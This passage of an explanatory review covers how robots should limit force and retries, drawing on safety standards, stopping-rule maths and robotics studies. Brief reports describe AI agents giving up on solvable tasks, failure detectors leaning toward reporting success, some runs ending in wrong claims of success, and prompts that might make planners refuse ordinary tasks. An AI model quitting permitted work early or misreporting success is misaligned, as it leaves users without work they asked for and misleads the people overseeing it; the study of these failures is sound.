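| No | No | 21.3 N·s | 73.0 N·s | 10.5 cm |
| Yes | No | 15.1 N·s | 22.9 N·s | 13.1 cm |
| No | Yes | 8.1 N·s | 3.3 N·s | 2.2 cm |
| Yes | Yes | 6.8 N·s | 1.2 N·s | 5.9 cm |

The filter reduced unwanted contact more than the penalty did, and the two together worked best. However, the penalty also made the board move further.

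Without the penalty, only 31% of the successful banana runs and 24% of the successful peg runs passed the filter, so most of the successes used more force than the researchers wanted.

These figures describe the demonstrations. Park, Kim and colleagues measured the success and speed of the policies trained on them, but not how hard those policies pressed. Gentler demonstrations probably lead to a gentler policy in familiar situations. They may not help with a stuck plug, because the filter removes every failure and every run in which the peg jammed hard. This leaves the policy even fewer examples of what to do when it is stuck.

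### What the safety standards cover

Industrial safety standards also limit force and speed, but mainly to protect people. The most important one for robot arms is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its first part applies to robot manufacturers and its second to the companies that install robots in workplaces. Markus Bechtel explains in SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* that the revision absorbed ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on robots that work directly with people. A central element is a set of biomechanical limits on the force and pressure a person's body may experience in a collision with a robot.

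IBF Solutions lists three ways for a robot to work with people under the revised standard. A person can guide the arm by hand. The robot can monitor its speed and its distance from people, so that it slows or stops before contact. Or it can limit its power and force, so that contact is possible but stays within the biomechanical limits. Robots that limit power and force usually work without a safety fence.

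A force limit set to protect a hand is too high to protect an egg, which broke at a grip of about 1 N per finger in Lee and Lim's experiment. Someone has to choose a separate limit for each fragile object, and a robot running a general-purpose policy may handle objects that nobody has tested.

The biomechanical limits also apply to each collision separately, so a robot stuck in a retry loop could bump the same person many times without exceeding them. The standard does require a risk assessment, in which a careful installer could treat repeated contact as a separate hazard.

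Some of the standard's other requirements are more relevant to a robot that stops and starts. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* lists speed limits, restart interlocks and monitored standstill among its topics. A restart interlock prevents a machine from restarting by itself after a safety stop, and monitored standstill checks that a stopped robot stays still. A frozen policy provides neither protection and may start moving the robot again.

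The second part of the standard does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access, according to ISO (2025). This excludes most homes, where many developers hope to use general-purpose robots.

### When the task needs more force

A useful limit has to be higher than the force the task needs and lower than the force that causes damage. Sometimes the two are far apart, but sometimes no single limit meets both conditions. For example, a plug may need 30 N to go in but have pins that bend at 20 N when it is slightly off-centre.

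Even when a high limit is acceptable, it protects much less. The hardest pushing task in Cufino and colleagues' experiment needed about 63 N. To allow that force at a stiffness of 1000 N/m, reference clipping would have to permit an error of 6.3 cm. The spring could then store about 2 J, roughly 160 times as much as with a 5 mm error.

Making the arm yield only in certain directions can ease the conflict. In *Force-Modulated Dexterity*, Yuan, Held and colleagues (2026) tested this on a robot hand that a person controlled with a glove. When the hand picked up a playing card, a finger pulled back if it pressed on the table with more than 3 N, while the rest of the motion continued. When cutting paper, the arm yielded sideways but not along the cut.

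Yielding in every direction reduced the force but often made the task fail. Card picking succeeded in 90.9% of trials with a stiff hand, 37.5% with a hand that yielded in every direction and 93.8% with one that yielded selectively. With a screwdriver, the stiff hand averaged 4.2 turns per episode, the hand that yielded in every direction 14.6 and the selectively yielding hand 34.7.

Selective yielding helped less when the hand turned a nut on a bolt. Force exceeded the safe threshold 27.4% of the time with the stiff hand and 23.3% of the time with selective yielding. Yielding in every direction reduced this to 8.0%, but the hand completed fewer turns. An engineer also has to choose the yielding directions for each task, which is difficult when the robot accepts arbitrary instructions.

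Adding a limit to a policy after training can also cause problems. Yuan and colleagues trained a card-picking policy on the operator's raw commands and added the force correction only when the policy ran. This policy lifted the card in none of 18 trials, while a policy trained on the corrected movements lifted it in 67% of trials. The correction changed how the hand responded to commands, and only the second policy had learned from movements that included that change.

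### Pressing gently without end

A limit that is too low for the task can create a retry loop. If a plug needs 8 N and the controller allows only 5 N, the limit makes the insertion impossible, and the arm presses with 5 N until something else ends the attempt. The timeouts with fixed clipping in Stranghöner and colleagues' comparison may be a mild form of this problem, although a person was steering the arm and may have needed only a little more time.

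Even gentle pressing can have a large effect if it lasts long enough. A 50 N knock lasting a tenth of a second delivers an impulse of 5 N·s, while a 5 N push lasting a minute delivers 300 N·s. A steel part would survive either, but a ripe tomato might survive the push at first and then slowly deform. The motors also draw current for as long as the push lasts.

A force limit can make each attempt safer, but the risk still accumulates over repeated attempts. Suppose a limit reduces the chance of damage from 2% per attempt to 0.5%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one damaging attempt reaches 33% after 80 attempts instead of 20. At the SO-101's pace of 53 seconds per attempt, an unattended loop would reach 80 attempts in about 70 minutes. Rah and Oh's gentler recovery program, which never raised its force limit, still broke some gears.

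The limit is more useful if it can also trigger a stop. If the controller keeps clipping the target while the hand barely moves, the arm is probably stuck, and a program could end the attempt after a second or two. The program has to check the hand's speed because the controller may also clip the target during fast movement through free air. Cufino and colleagues' stall detector works in a similar way.

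A stop that depends on force alone would miss prolonged, gentle pressing. He and Deng's simulation ends an attempt when the force reaches 75 N, which catches a violent collision but not an arm that presses with 8 N for the whole 25-second episode. The stop therefore needs a time condition too. Even then, it ends only the current attempt, not an outer loop that keeps starting new ones.

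## How many attempts should a robot be allowed?

The simplest way to end an outer loop is a retry budget of, say, three attempts. Whether three is sensible depends on how much time and damage an attempt risks, how disruptive it is to call a person, and how likely the next attempt is to succeed after a failure.

### When a failure changes nothing

Suppose each attempt succeeds with a known probability p and costs c, which covers time, wear and risk together. A person can always step in and settle the matter at a cost of H. Calling the person now costs H. Making one more attempt, and calling only if it fails, costs c + (1 − p)H on average. The attempt is the better choice whenever

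pH > c

Suppose the next attempt has a probability p = 0.6 of succeeding, and calling a person to help costs as much as five attempts. If each attempt costs c, trying once more costs c and saves an average of 0.6 × 5c = 3c by making the call less likely, so the robot should try again.

The number of past failures does not appear in this formula. If p and c stay the same, a robot that was right to make its first attempt is also right to make its hundredth after 99 failures. This sounds absurd only because 99 failures in a row would convince anyone that p was not really 0.6. If p really is 0.6, three failures in a row would occur about 6% of the time through bad luck, and a robot limited to three attempts would then call a person even though a fourth attempt would still have a 60% chance of success.

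A constant risk of damage doesn't change this. It raises c, which may make even the first attempt a bad idea, but it gives no reason to stop at the fourth attempt rather than the third. A limit makes sense only if failures change the estimate of p, or if attempts make things progressively worse, for example by heating a motor or wedging a plug. Suppose p stays at 0.6, the first attempt costs c, and each later attempt costs 25% more than the one before. If human help costs 5c, the sixth attempt would cost 3.05c and save only 3c on average, so the robot should stop after five failures.

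### When a failure is evidence

In practice, nobody knows p exactly, and the task may be infeasible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the task is impossible, and that each attempt otherwise has a 60% chance of success. Every failure then makes it more likely that the task is impossible. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is feasible after n failures is

0.8 × 0.4ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.4ⁿ + 0.2)

Multiplying this by 0.6 gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The last two columns of the table show the average total cost if the robot calls a person after that many failures, with H = 5c.

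| Failures so far | Chance that the task is feasible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Total cost if the robot stops here | Total cost if each attempt costs 1.5c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.48 | 5.00c | 5.00c |
| 1 | 62% | 0.37 | 3.60c | 4.10c |
| 2 | 39% | 0.23 | 3.16c | 3.92c |
| 3 | 20% | 0.12 | 3.10c | 4.03c |
| 4 | 9% | 0.06 | 3.20c | 4.25c |
| 10 | under 0.1% | under 0.001 | 4.33c | 6.00c |

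With H = 5c, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.2. The third attempt has a 0.23 chance and the fourth 0.12, so the robot should stop after three failures. If each attempt also has a 2% chance of breaking a part worth 25c, the average cost of an attempt rises to 1.5c and the required chance of success to 0.3, so the robot should stop after two failures.

Having a limit matters much more than its exact value. Limits of two, three and four differ in cost by about 3%, while a limit of ten costs 40% more than a limit of three. With no limit, the average cost is infinite, because the robot never stops in a fifth of cases.

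The right limit depends on how common impossible tasks are. If half of all tasks are impossible, the robot should stop after one failure, but if only 1% are, it should stop after six. An engineer who sets a limit of three for every task is assuming a value for this share, probably without having measured it.

Retrying can be futile even when the task is possible. If a calibration error always sends the gripper 2 cm too far left, the robot will keep missing an object that another robot could pick up. The stopping rule therefore depends on how much of a failure is due to chance and how much is due to a cause that will still be there on the next attempt.

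Some evidence suggests that early retries help more than later ones. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose AI models direct control of simulated arms on 22 long tasks, with no trained robot policy in between. With the better of two interfaces, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of all subtasks within one try, 43% within two, and 50% after five or more. The second try added 9 percentage points, and all later tries together added only 7. These figures don't give the chance that any single retry works, because the totals include subtasks that the model never reached or did not retry. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern with trained policies, whose success rose quickly over the early attempts and then levelled off.

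Easy cases succeed early and hard ones remain, so the average success rate of later attempts falls even if repeating an attempt does no harm. A flattening curve therefore does not prove that any one robot's chances fall as it keeps trying. This hardly matters when deciding whether to stop, since a robot that has failed four times is probably facing one of the hard cases.

### A retry limit on a real arm

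Telrandhe and Sharma used the SO-101 arm to compare a scheduler with no retry limit to one that called a person after two consecutive failures. Both also called for help whenever the cube was out of reach. The arm ran five sessions of about ten minutes each on 12 and 13 October 2026.

| | No limit | Limit of two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 2 |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (79%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
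| Execution time spent on failures | 27% | 36% |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Calls for a person per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |
| Longest run of failures | 2 | 3 |

The arm did worse on every measure with the limit, but the limit probably caused little of the difference. It doesn't directly affect how well the arm grasps a cube, and a gap in success rates this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

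The limit did not help because the arm never failed more than twice in a row even without it, so a limit of two would have had nothing to cut short. Failures also showed no sign of clustering. The arm put the cube in the tray in 28 of 47 attempts overall (60%), and in 8 of 13 attempts that came straight after a failure (62%). The formula assumes this kind of steady success rate when p is constant, and in that case a limit only adds calls for help.

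Thirteen attempts are too few to be conclusive, though. A 95% interval around 8 out of 13 runs from about 36% to 82%. The worked example's fall from 0.48 to 0.37 after one failure would be easy to miss in a sample this small.

The limit also caused little of the extra human time. The scheduler stopped three times because of it, twice unnecessarily, and the three stops together added only 0.8 of the 10.4 seconds per success. Another 7.1 seconds went on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which could have happened under either rule, and 2.5 on setting up the sessions. The 130-second repair alone accounts for about 6 of the 10.4 seconds.

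The comparison is also limited as evidence about retry loops, because Telrandhe and Sharma had largely fixed the failure that motivated the retry limit before they tested it. They had retrained *retrieve*, the policy that had hovered above the cube, with 25 extra demonstrations that started from failure states, and it then succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts. A retry limit mainly protects against persistent failures, and these five sessions contained hardly any.

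Telrandhe and Sharma also replayed the logs with a rule that weighs the benefit of asking a person for help against the time it takes. In their setup, the person only puts the cube back and the robot must still finish the task, so the benefit of asking is the chance of success from a fresh start minus the chance right after a failure. They valued a success at 50 seconds of robot time and counted each reset as 8.8 seconds of human time. If a second of human time counts the same as a second of robot time, a reset is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least about 17 percentage points.

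The estimated benefit of requesting help was negative at all ten decision points, so the rule never requested it, even when the replay weighted human time at a twentieth of robot time. It would have skipped both unnecessary stops. This is sensible, but a scheduler that never requests help would have done the same. The replay doesn't show whether the rule would request help when a failure persists.

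Telrandhe and Sharma plan 20 sessions for each of four schedulers, including one that runs the cost-aware rule on the arm. The comparison so far shows that a limit of two can be useless on a feasible task with scattered failures, but it isn't evidence that robots can do without limits.

A count of consecutive failures resets to zero after each success, so an arm that fails every other attempt would never reach a limit of two, however much time it wasted. Counting attempts also ignores how long each one takes. Most failed attempts to put the cube in the tray were short, but seven ran close to the 48-second cap. A limit on total time would account for this difference. It should include the time between attempts, since returning the arm to its home pose and waiting for the detector took about a quarter of all robot time.

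### What working systems allow

Some systems allow just one retry. *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* allows it after an empty grasp. The study left the grasping model unchanged and compared the whole system with a single unmonitored attempt by the same model, with ten trials per scene for each method.

| Scene | Single attempt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
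| One object | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Similar objects, told apart by colour or position | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Target next to a distracting object | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Several identical targets | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The retry accounts for little of this improvement. In a separate test on ambiguous scenes, the full system succeeded in ten of ten trials, compared with nine without the retry and four without the step that hides the other objects from the grasping model. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing the right object. The budget guarantees that the robot stops, but a success rate doesn't measure that. Stopping matters most in scenes with no valid target, which the experiments included but the published success rates do not cover.

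A budget can also control when the robot tries something stronger. In Shen and colleagues' system, the supervising model must wait for two verified failures on the same part of the task before it can move the arm. The count does not reset if the model rewords the instruction. Some events, such as a dropped object or an unsafe motion, allow it to step in sooner.

Each takeover can last up to 1.5 times the skill's usual duration, or 25 seconds of simulated motion if nobody has measured that duration. It ends early after 7.5 seconds without progress. Its steps also count towards the episode's limit, so a long recovery leaves less time for the rest of the task.

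In 200 simulated kitchen scenes, supervision by GPT-6 Astra raised the number of successes from 115 to 141. The supervised robot completed 37 scenes that the policy had failed alone, but failed 11 that the policy had completed. In two of those 11, the first takeover used about half the steps. In three others, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover program then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. Shen and colleagues did not compare a threshold of two failures with one or three, so the gain doesn't show that two is the best threshold.

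Many retry budgets apply to a single step, so a limit of three attempts per step allows 30 attempts in a ten-step task. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervising program that avoids this by giving each type of recovery action its own budget and setting a total for all of them. The program records how much it has used in a persistent log, so it can reconstruct the count after a restart.

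The program also responds differently to different failures. If the robot can't find the target, it looks again and then changes the viewpoint. If the robot makes no progress, the program replans the movement and then switches to another skill. After an unsafe action, it stops the robot and hands control to a person. It can also prevent the robot from repeating a failed action unless there is new evidence.

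The budget does not count retries inside a single skill, so each skill still needs its own time limit. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the system on a four-legged robot that navigated and photographed a warehouse but did not manipulate anything. They do not report how well the budgets work.

The idea of tying a budget to the cost of a person's help is older than these systems. Telrandhe and Sharma trace it to *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2018), in which a robot learns one policy for a task and another for resetting the scene. The robot abandons an attempt if it predicts it could not undo the result. The reset policy gets a fixed number of attempts before a person has to reset the scene by hand. That number should depend on the cost of the manual reset, which corresponds to H in the stopping rule.

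### Ending a failing attempt early

A robot can get more out of its budget by abandoning an attempt that is going badly, but it will sometimes abandon one that would have succeeded. In *Optimal decision making in robotic assembly and other trial-and-error tasks*, Watson and Correll (2023) worked out when abandoning attempts saves time.

Their model essentially calculates the average total time to the first success by dividing the average length of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If half of all attempts fail, and a success takes 40 seconds and a failure 60, the average attempt lasts 50 seconds and the robot needs 100 seconds on average to succeed.

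Now suppose a program predicts failure after 30 seconds and stops the attempt. It stops 80% of the attempts that would have failed and 10% of those that would have succeeded. The average attempt shrinks to 37.5 seconds and the chance of success falls to 45%, so the total drops to 83 seconds. If the program wrongly stopped 40% of the good attempts, the total would rise to 120 seconds. Stopping early saves time only if the program wrongly stops less than about 27% of the good attempts.

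Watson and Correll tested the idea on a real arm that fitted a bearing into a plate. In each attempt, the arm twisted the bearing, backed off and pressed down, up to six times. They shifted the starting position at random so that about half of the attempts failed. A neural network predicted failure from the forces and torques at the wrist. Over 120 runs with each method, stopping early reduced the average time to success by about 18%, from 101.6 to 83.4 seconds. The model's predictions were within 3% of the measured times.

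The model assumes that the robot can always start again. No part jammed during the insertions, and every task was feasible, so the experiment didn't test early stopping when success is impossible. In that case, early stopping would shorten each futile attempt but would not end the loop.

Early stopping also affects the retry budget, because an abandoned attempt is weaker evidence that the task is impossible than one that runs to the end. In the example with a 20% chance of an impossible task, if a program wrongly stops 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded, the chance of failing a feasible attempt rises from 40% to 46%. After three failures, the chance that the task is feasible is then 28% instead of 20%. The robot should still stop there if H = 5c, but it might need a larger budget with a more error-prone program.

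### Spending the budget on different attempts

Three attempts help much less if the second and third repeat the first. Suppose 60% of approach angles would work in a given scene. A robot that picks an angle at random for each attempt has a 94% chance of success within three attempts, while one that picks a random angle once and repeats it has a 60% chance.

In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), an AI coding agent, Claude Code, repeatedly rewrote the program controlling a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red cube on a green one. In the seventeenth revision, the agent added a retry after a missed grasp. The retry ran in about 20% of episodes, but the arm succeeded in six of ten trials, down from eight of ten before the change.

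A difference of two trials could easily be chance, but the agent found a good reason why the retry had not helped. The retry used the same 1.5 cm offset as the first attempt, so it tended to miss in the same way. The agent changed the offset for the retry, but the same variable also controlled where the arm put the cube down, so some placements now went wrong. Success was 76% with this change and reached 83% once the agent gave each cube its own offset.

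Whether a retry changes the right thing depends on why the last attempt failed. Sharma and colleagues sorted failed attempts by cause. When the plan was good but the movement was imprecise, the next attempt succeeded 33% of the time for Astra and 37% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In such cases, a small correction is often enough.

The robot needs a new plan after a wrong approach, such as reaching from above for a block that the arm could grasp only from the side. Fable recovered from such failures 26% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, repeated a wrong approach in 76% of its retries and recovered only 2% of the time. If a model had misunderstood the scene, further tries barely helped. A sensible retry limit would therefore allow more attempts after a near miss than after a repeated wrong approach.

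Repeating a command adds little by itself. As a control, Shen and colleagues reissued the original instruction every eight seconds without any supervision. The robot completed 113 of 200 scenes, compared with 115 for the policy alone. The outcome differed in 36 scenes, with 17 new successes and 19 new failures. Repeating the command did not change the scene or the arm's position, so these differences look like ordinary variation between runs.

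Hao and colleagues tried to make each attempt different by learning from the last one. Their method, Failure-Aware Retry, uses a second network to estimate how close the robot is to success. After a failed attempt, the method finds the action chunks during which this estimate fell most, samples alternatives from the policy, and keeps those the network rates highest. It then trains the policy for 1.5 to 3 seconds to shift it away from the failed chunks and towards the alternatives. The next attempt also includes small random changes to the motion.

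| Simulated tasks | One attempt | Up to five plain attempts | Up to five adapted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks from ManiSkill and robosuite | 47.0% | 59.1% | 63.4% |
| Three tasks from RoboMimic | 52.2% | 64.9% | 70.9% |

Most of the improvement came from retrying alone, and adapting the policy added another 4 to 6 percentage points. The gain from adapting on the first set of tasks is smaller than the variation between random seeds, so the second set is better evidence that adapting helps.

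A much simpler change, slight random variation in the motion, worked almost as well. Across six task settings, plain retries reached 68.3%, random changes alone 72.0%, learning alone 72.8%, and the two together 74.9%. An engineer who can't retrain a policy during operation might therefore get much of the benefit from random variation alone.

A different attempt isn't always better. When Hao and colleagues trained the policy to avoid its failed actions without showing it better alternatives, its success rate fell to 61.3%, lower than with plain retrying. Increasing the random changes with each retry did not help either.

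A failed attempt can also make what the robot learned from earlier attempts obsolete. In one example, the gripper pushed a can away as it closed. Avoiding the previous motion was then a poor guide, because the can had moved. Failure-Aware Retry changed how the policy behaved at contact, and the arm picked up the can on the second attempt.

On a real arm with up to three attempts, the method raised average success across three tasks by 11.7 percentage points over a single attempt, or seven more successes in 60 episodes. Some of that gain presumably came just from having more attempts. The researchers smoothed the random changes on the arm because abrupt ones can damage it. The method has no failure detector, so it relied on time limits and on feedback from outside the policy about whether each attempt had worked.

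## How can a robot tell that another attempt is futile?

A retry budget stops the robot after a fixed amount of trying, whether or not the next attempt would have worked. A give-up criterion requires a judgement about the task, and researchers have studied three such judgements. Before starting, a robot can judge that the task is infeasible. After an attempt, it can judge that the attempt failed, or that no further attempt will succeed. Only the last of these is a reason to end a retry loop, and it is the least measured. It is also the hardest to make, because a single image can show that an object is missing or that a grasp has missed, but not whether later attempts would succeed.

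### Declining before the first attempt

When a vision-language model plans and a policy moves the arm, the planner could decline an infeasible task at the start. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested how often planners do this. They took 1,250 images from five robot datasets and generated 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or ask about. A program built the instructions from scene descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an error in a description could make a feasible instruction count as infeasible.

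| Problem | Example | Instructions | Average share declined, six models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Hand over a rubber duck that isn't there | 1,250 | 41% | 75% |
| Ambiguous object | Move "the wooden block" when there are several | 420 | 3% | 6% |
| Personal preference | Hand over "my favorite drink" | 242 | 25% | 60% |
| Too little information | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 12% | 24% |
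| Physically impossible | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 9% | 26% |
| Missing ability | Smell an orange | 1,067 | 18% | 45% |
| Contradiction | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 24% | 36% |
| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 12% | 29% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined the most instructions (39.0%), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (26.4%), Llama 4 Maverick (18.8%), Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (16.5%), GPT-5.4 (12.9%) and Qwen 3.5 27B (9.2%). Gemini Robotics ER is the only one of the six built for robots. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better. More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 Mini, which declined 14.2% of the instructions without extra reasoning and 9.8% at the highest setting.

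The physically impossible tasks are the closest to a retry loop, but there are only 50 of them. GPT-5.4 declined one.

The low scores are partly due to the prompt, which asked the model to describe how it would complete the task and didn't mention declining. When Yeke and colleagues added rules for when to decline, Gemini Robotics ER's score rose from 18.2% to 90.8% on a subset of 1,000 instructions, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 15.4% to 88.3%. A similar sentence had no such effect on the policies that Jang and colleagues tested, so this remedy belongs in the planner. However, the benchmark contains no feasible instructions, so a planner that declined everything would score 100%. The results don't show how many ordinary tasks the new prompt would make a robot refuse.

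A check before the start also has a limit that better models won't remove. A glued bottle cap looks like any other cap, and a plug with a bent pin may look fine from above. The robot finds out only by trying. (Jang and colleagues' gate would not catch these cases either.)

### Noticing that an attempt has failed

Many systems use a vision-language model to judge from images whether an attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measures how reliable these judgements are. It contains 2,197 real attempts from 14 sources, and 75% of the failures were not staged. Detectors are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures they recognise, so guessing scores 0.5. The best mean score was 0.77.

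The detectors were nearly perfect when an object's visible motion showed whether the attempt had worked, but close to chance when the outcome depended on whether two things were touching. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, none scored above 0.60. When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to report success. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

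The effect of a 0.77 score on a retry loop depends on which errors the detector makes. Suppose each attempt at a feasible task succeeds 60% of the time, and the robot tries again whenever the detector reports a failure.

| Detector | Successes recognised | Failures recognised | Retries that follow an actual success | Reported successes that are false | False success within three attempts at an impossible task |
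|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77, even errors | 77% | 77% | 31% | 17% | 54% |
| 0.77, leaning towards success | 90% | 64% | 19% | 21% | 74% |
| 0.60, even errors | 60% | 60% | 50% | 31% | 78% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The fourth and fifth columns describe the first attempt. The last column assumes that the detector's errors are independent.)

If the robot mistakes a success for a failure, it retries a step it has already completed and may pull out a plug that was in place. If it doesn't notice that a grasp has failed, it moves on to the next step with an empty gripper.

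On an impossible task, the first detector would end the loop only when it wrongly reported success, after about four attempts on average. A perfect detector would never end the loop, so better failure detection makes this kind of loop longer unless something else counts the failures.

A real detector's errors are unlikely to be independent from one attempt to the next. If the gripper always hides the plug from the camera, the detector may report a failure after every attempt, and the robot could keep retrying a task that it finished on the first try.

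### Going back instead of quitting

In *CycleVLA*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to catch failures just before a subtask ends. They trained a version of OpenVLA to output two extra numbers with each action: a stop signal for the end of the current subtask and an estimate of progress from 0 to 1. The progress labels come from timing, so a moment nine tenths of the way through a demonstrated subtask has the label 0.9.

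When the estimate reaches 0.9, GPT-5.2 uses images from two cameras to decide whether the robot should continue or go back. If the object has dropped, for example, the robot returns to the grasp by replaying its recorded movements in reverse. The policy then samples eight action chunks and carries out the one most similar to the others, since successful motions tend to resemble one another. This raised average success on LIBERO from 89.3% to 95.3%.

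The same warnings were much worse as a reason to quit. When Ma and colleagues ended the episode at every predicted failure, success fell to 79.7%. The policy without any correction succeeded 89.3% of the time, so quitting ended about 11% of the episodes that would have succeeded. After a false alarm, a robot that goes back and tries again loses some time, but a robot that gives up fails the task.

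Ma and colleagues suggest that a model asked to predict failure tends to report a failure. The bias in *FailBench* is the opposite, towards success, so the wording of the question may affect the answer as much as the images do.

CycleVLA limits retries per subtask, but when the robot reaches the limit, the program finishes the subtask as if nothing were wrong and moves on. It also checks for failure only once the progress estimate is high. If an arm hovers above a cube, the estimate may never reach 90%, and then only the time limit would end the episode. As with Landeg and Tambe's method, retracing the arm's path doesn't restore the object. All tests so far have been in simulation.

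### When can an attempt still succeed?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, come closest to measuring futility directly. They define how recoverable a situation is as the best chance of success still available in the time left:

V(s) = the highest value of P(success in the remaining time | s, a), over all available actions a

Here, s is the state of the robot and the scene, and a is something the robot could do next, such as carry on or run a recovery routine. A state counts as recoverable if V is at least 0.5. The recoverability horizon is the last recoverable moment of an episode.

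A simulator can return to exactly the same state many times, which makes it possible to estimate V. The researchers saved the state at the end of every action chunk, then restarted from each saved point four to 16 times with small random changes to the motion. From each point, the robot either continued as before or ran a fixed recovery routine. In that routine, it paused, lowered and opened the gripper if it was closed, and backed away before the policy resumed.

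OpenVLA-OFT, a further-trained version of OpenVLA, failed 66 times when run on 481 altered versions of LIBERO tasks. In 52 of those failures, no saved point was recoverable by continuing. In the other 14, the horizon typically came at step 44 of 220, about seven steps after the first grasp attempt. The robot then spent the remaining 80% of the episode with less than an even chance of success.

With the recovery routine as a second option, 34 of the 66 failures had a recoverable point, and the typical horizon moved to step 64. But for π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with or without the routine, and for a deliberately weakened OpenVLA-OFT, the routine reduced the number from 51 to 41 of 87. Whether another attempt is futile can therefore depend on whether the robot is able to back away or can only carry on.

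The verdict can also depend on the time limit. In an early version of the analysis, replacing the time left with a fresh allowance changed the verdict for 29 of the 55 π0.5 failures. Many of these attempts were impossible only because too little time was left.

### Is it worth acting on an alarm?

A real robot can't rerun the same moment 16 times, so a runtime monitor, a separate program that watches execution and raises an alarm, has to estimate the chance of success from what it can observe. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested several such monitors. The simplest tracks how long the hand has gone without moving more than 1 cm between action chunks. Others use the jerkiness of commands, differences between sampled actions, or the policy's internal activity.

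In the main test, an alarm ended the attempt and reset the scene. The researchers treated one reset as equivalent to ten typical successful episodes. On OpenVLA-OFT, the no-movement monitor caught 88% of failures, at step 133 on average. Stopping there saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. Interrupting a good episode lost the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, and there were more than six good episodes for every failure. The monitor would therefore save at least as much as it lost only if it interrupted at most 1.0% of the good episodes, but it interrupted 7.25%.

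Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8% to 3.3%. No monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons, although the monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on the usual measures of detection quality. Using the recovery routine instead of a reset reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still did not make any monitor clearly worthwhile on the two full-strength policies. Some monitors were worthwhile on the weakened policies, which failed more often.

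We can learn little about endless loops from these results, because episodes without intervention still ended at 220 steps. If that limit were ten times longer and the no-movement monitor behaved the same, the paper's formula would put the acceptable false-alarm rate at about 19% of good episodes, and the monitor would be well worth having. A monitor is much less useful on a robot that already has a tight time limit.

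The cost model also assumes that a reset gives the robot an ordinary chance of success. This is reasonable after the robot drops a block, but not when a cap is glued on, because each new attempt is as hopeless as the last. *RESCUE* addresses whether to continue the current attempt, but not whether to start another. All the failures it studied were timeouts in simulation, and it assigned no penalty for damage.

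### How language-model agents give up

Unlike an ordinary policy, a general-purpose AI model can report in words that it is giving up. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on 90 simulated puzzles, such as separating two interlocked pieces or threading a rope. The models write programs that send short sequences of target positions for the joints or the hand, rather than using a learned robot policy. One version of each task gives the model camera images and a single try without resets, and the other gives it full access to the simulator, including resets. Most sessions last up to about three hours.

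The agents differed sharply in how their failed runs ended.

| Agent | Solved from camera images | Failed runs, both versions | Used up the budget | Gave up, citing time | Gave up for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 181 | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35% | 222 | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31% | 239 | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29% | 230 | 2% | 56% | 30% |
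| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 7% | 436 | 58% | 26% | 6% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 6% | 447 | 1% | 42% | 22% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4% | 459 | 14% | 43% | 11% |

(The remaining runs ended in other ways, such as a rule violation or a wrong claim of success. The give-up figures are estimates from a sample of transcripts.)

The researchers verified a solution to every puzzle, so no agent that gave up was facing an impossible task. Some agents may still have been right that they could not finish in time. About half of the give-ups came with less than 30 minutes left, but nearly a quarter came with more than an hour left.

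Agents that kept trying succeeded fairly often. Astra, Sol and Argon each solved 25 to 29 runs in the last half hour, which is 7% to 10% of all their successes. Opus solved two in that time. This doesn't prove that Opus would have gained as much by continuing, since the agents differ in other ways. With full simulator access, Opus had solved more puzzles than any other agent after two hours.

The agents that gave up were not obviously better at recognising a hopeless step than those that ran out of budget. In 48% of the failed runs with timing data, the agent was stuck on its last step, meaning that it spent at least a third of the run on that step and failed at it at least three times. This share was almost the same for agents that ran out of budget and agents that gave up for lack of time. The typical number of failed attempts on that step was also similar, at 15 when the agent ran out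 of budget and 13 when it gave up. In one run, Sol spent 89% of its time trying to snap a lampshade onto its base and failed all 28 times.

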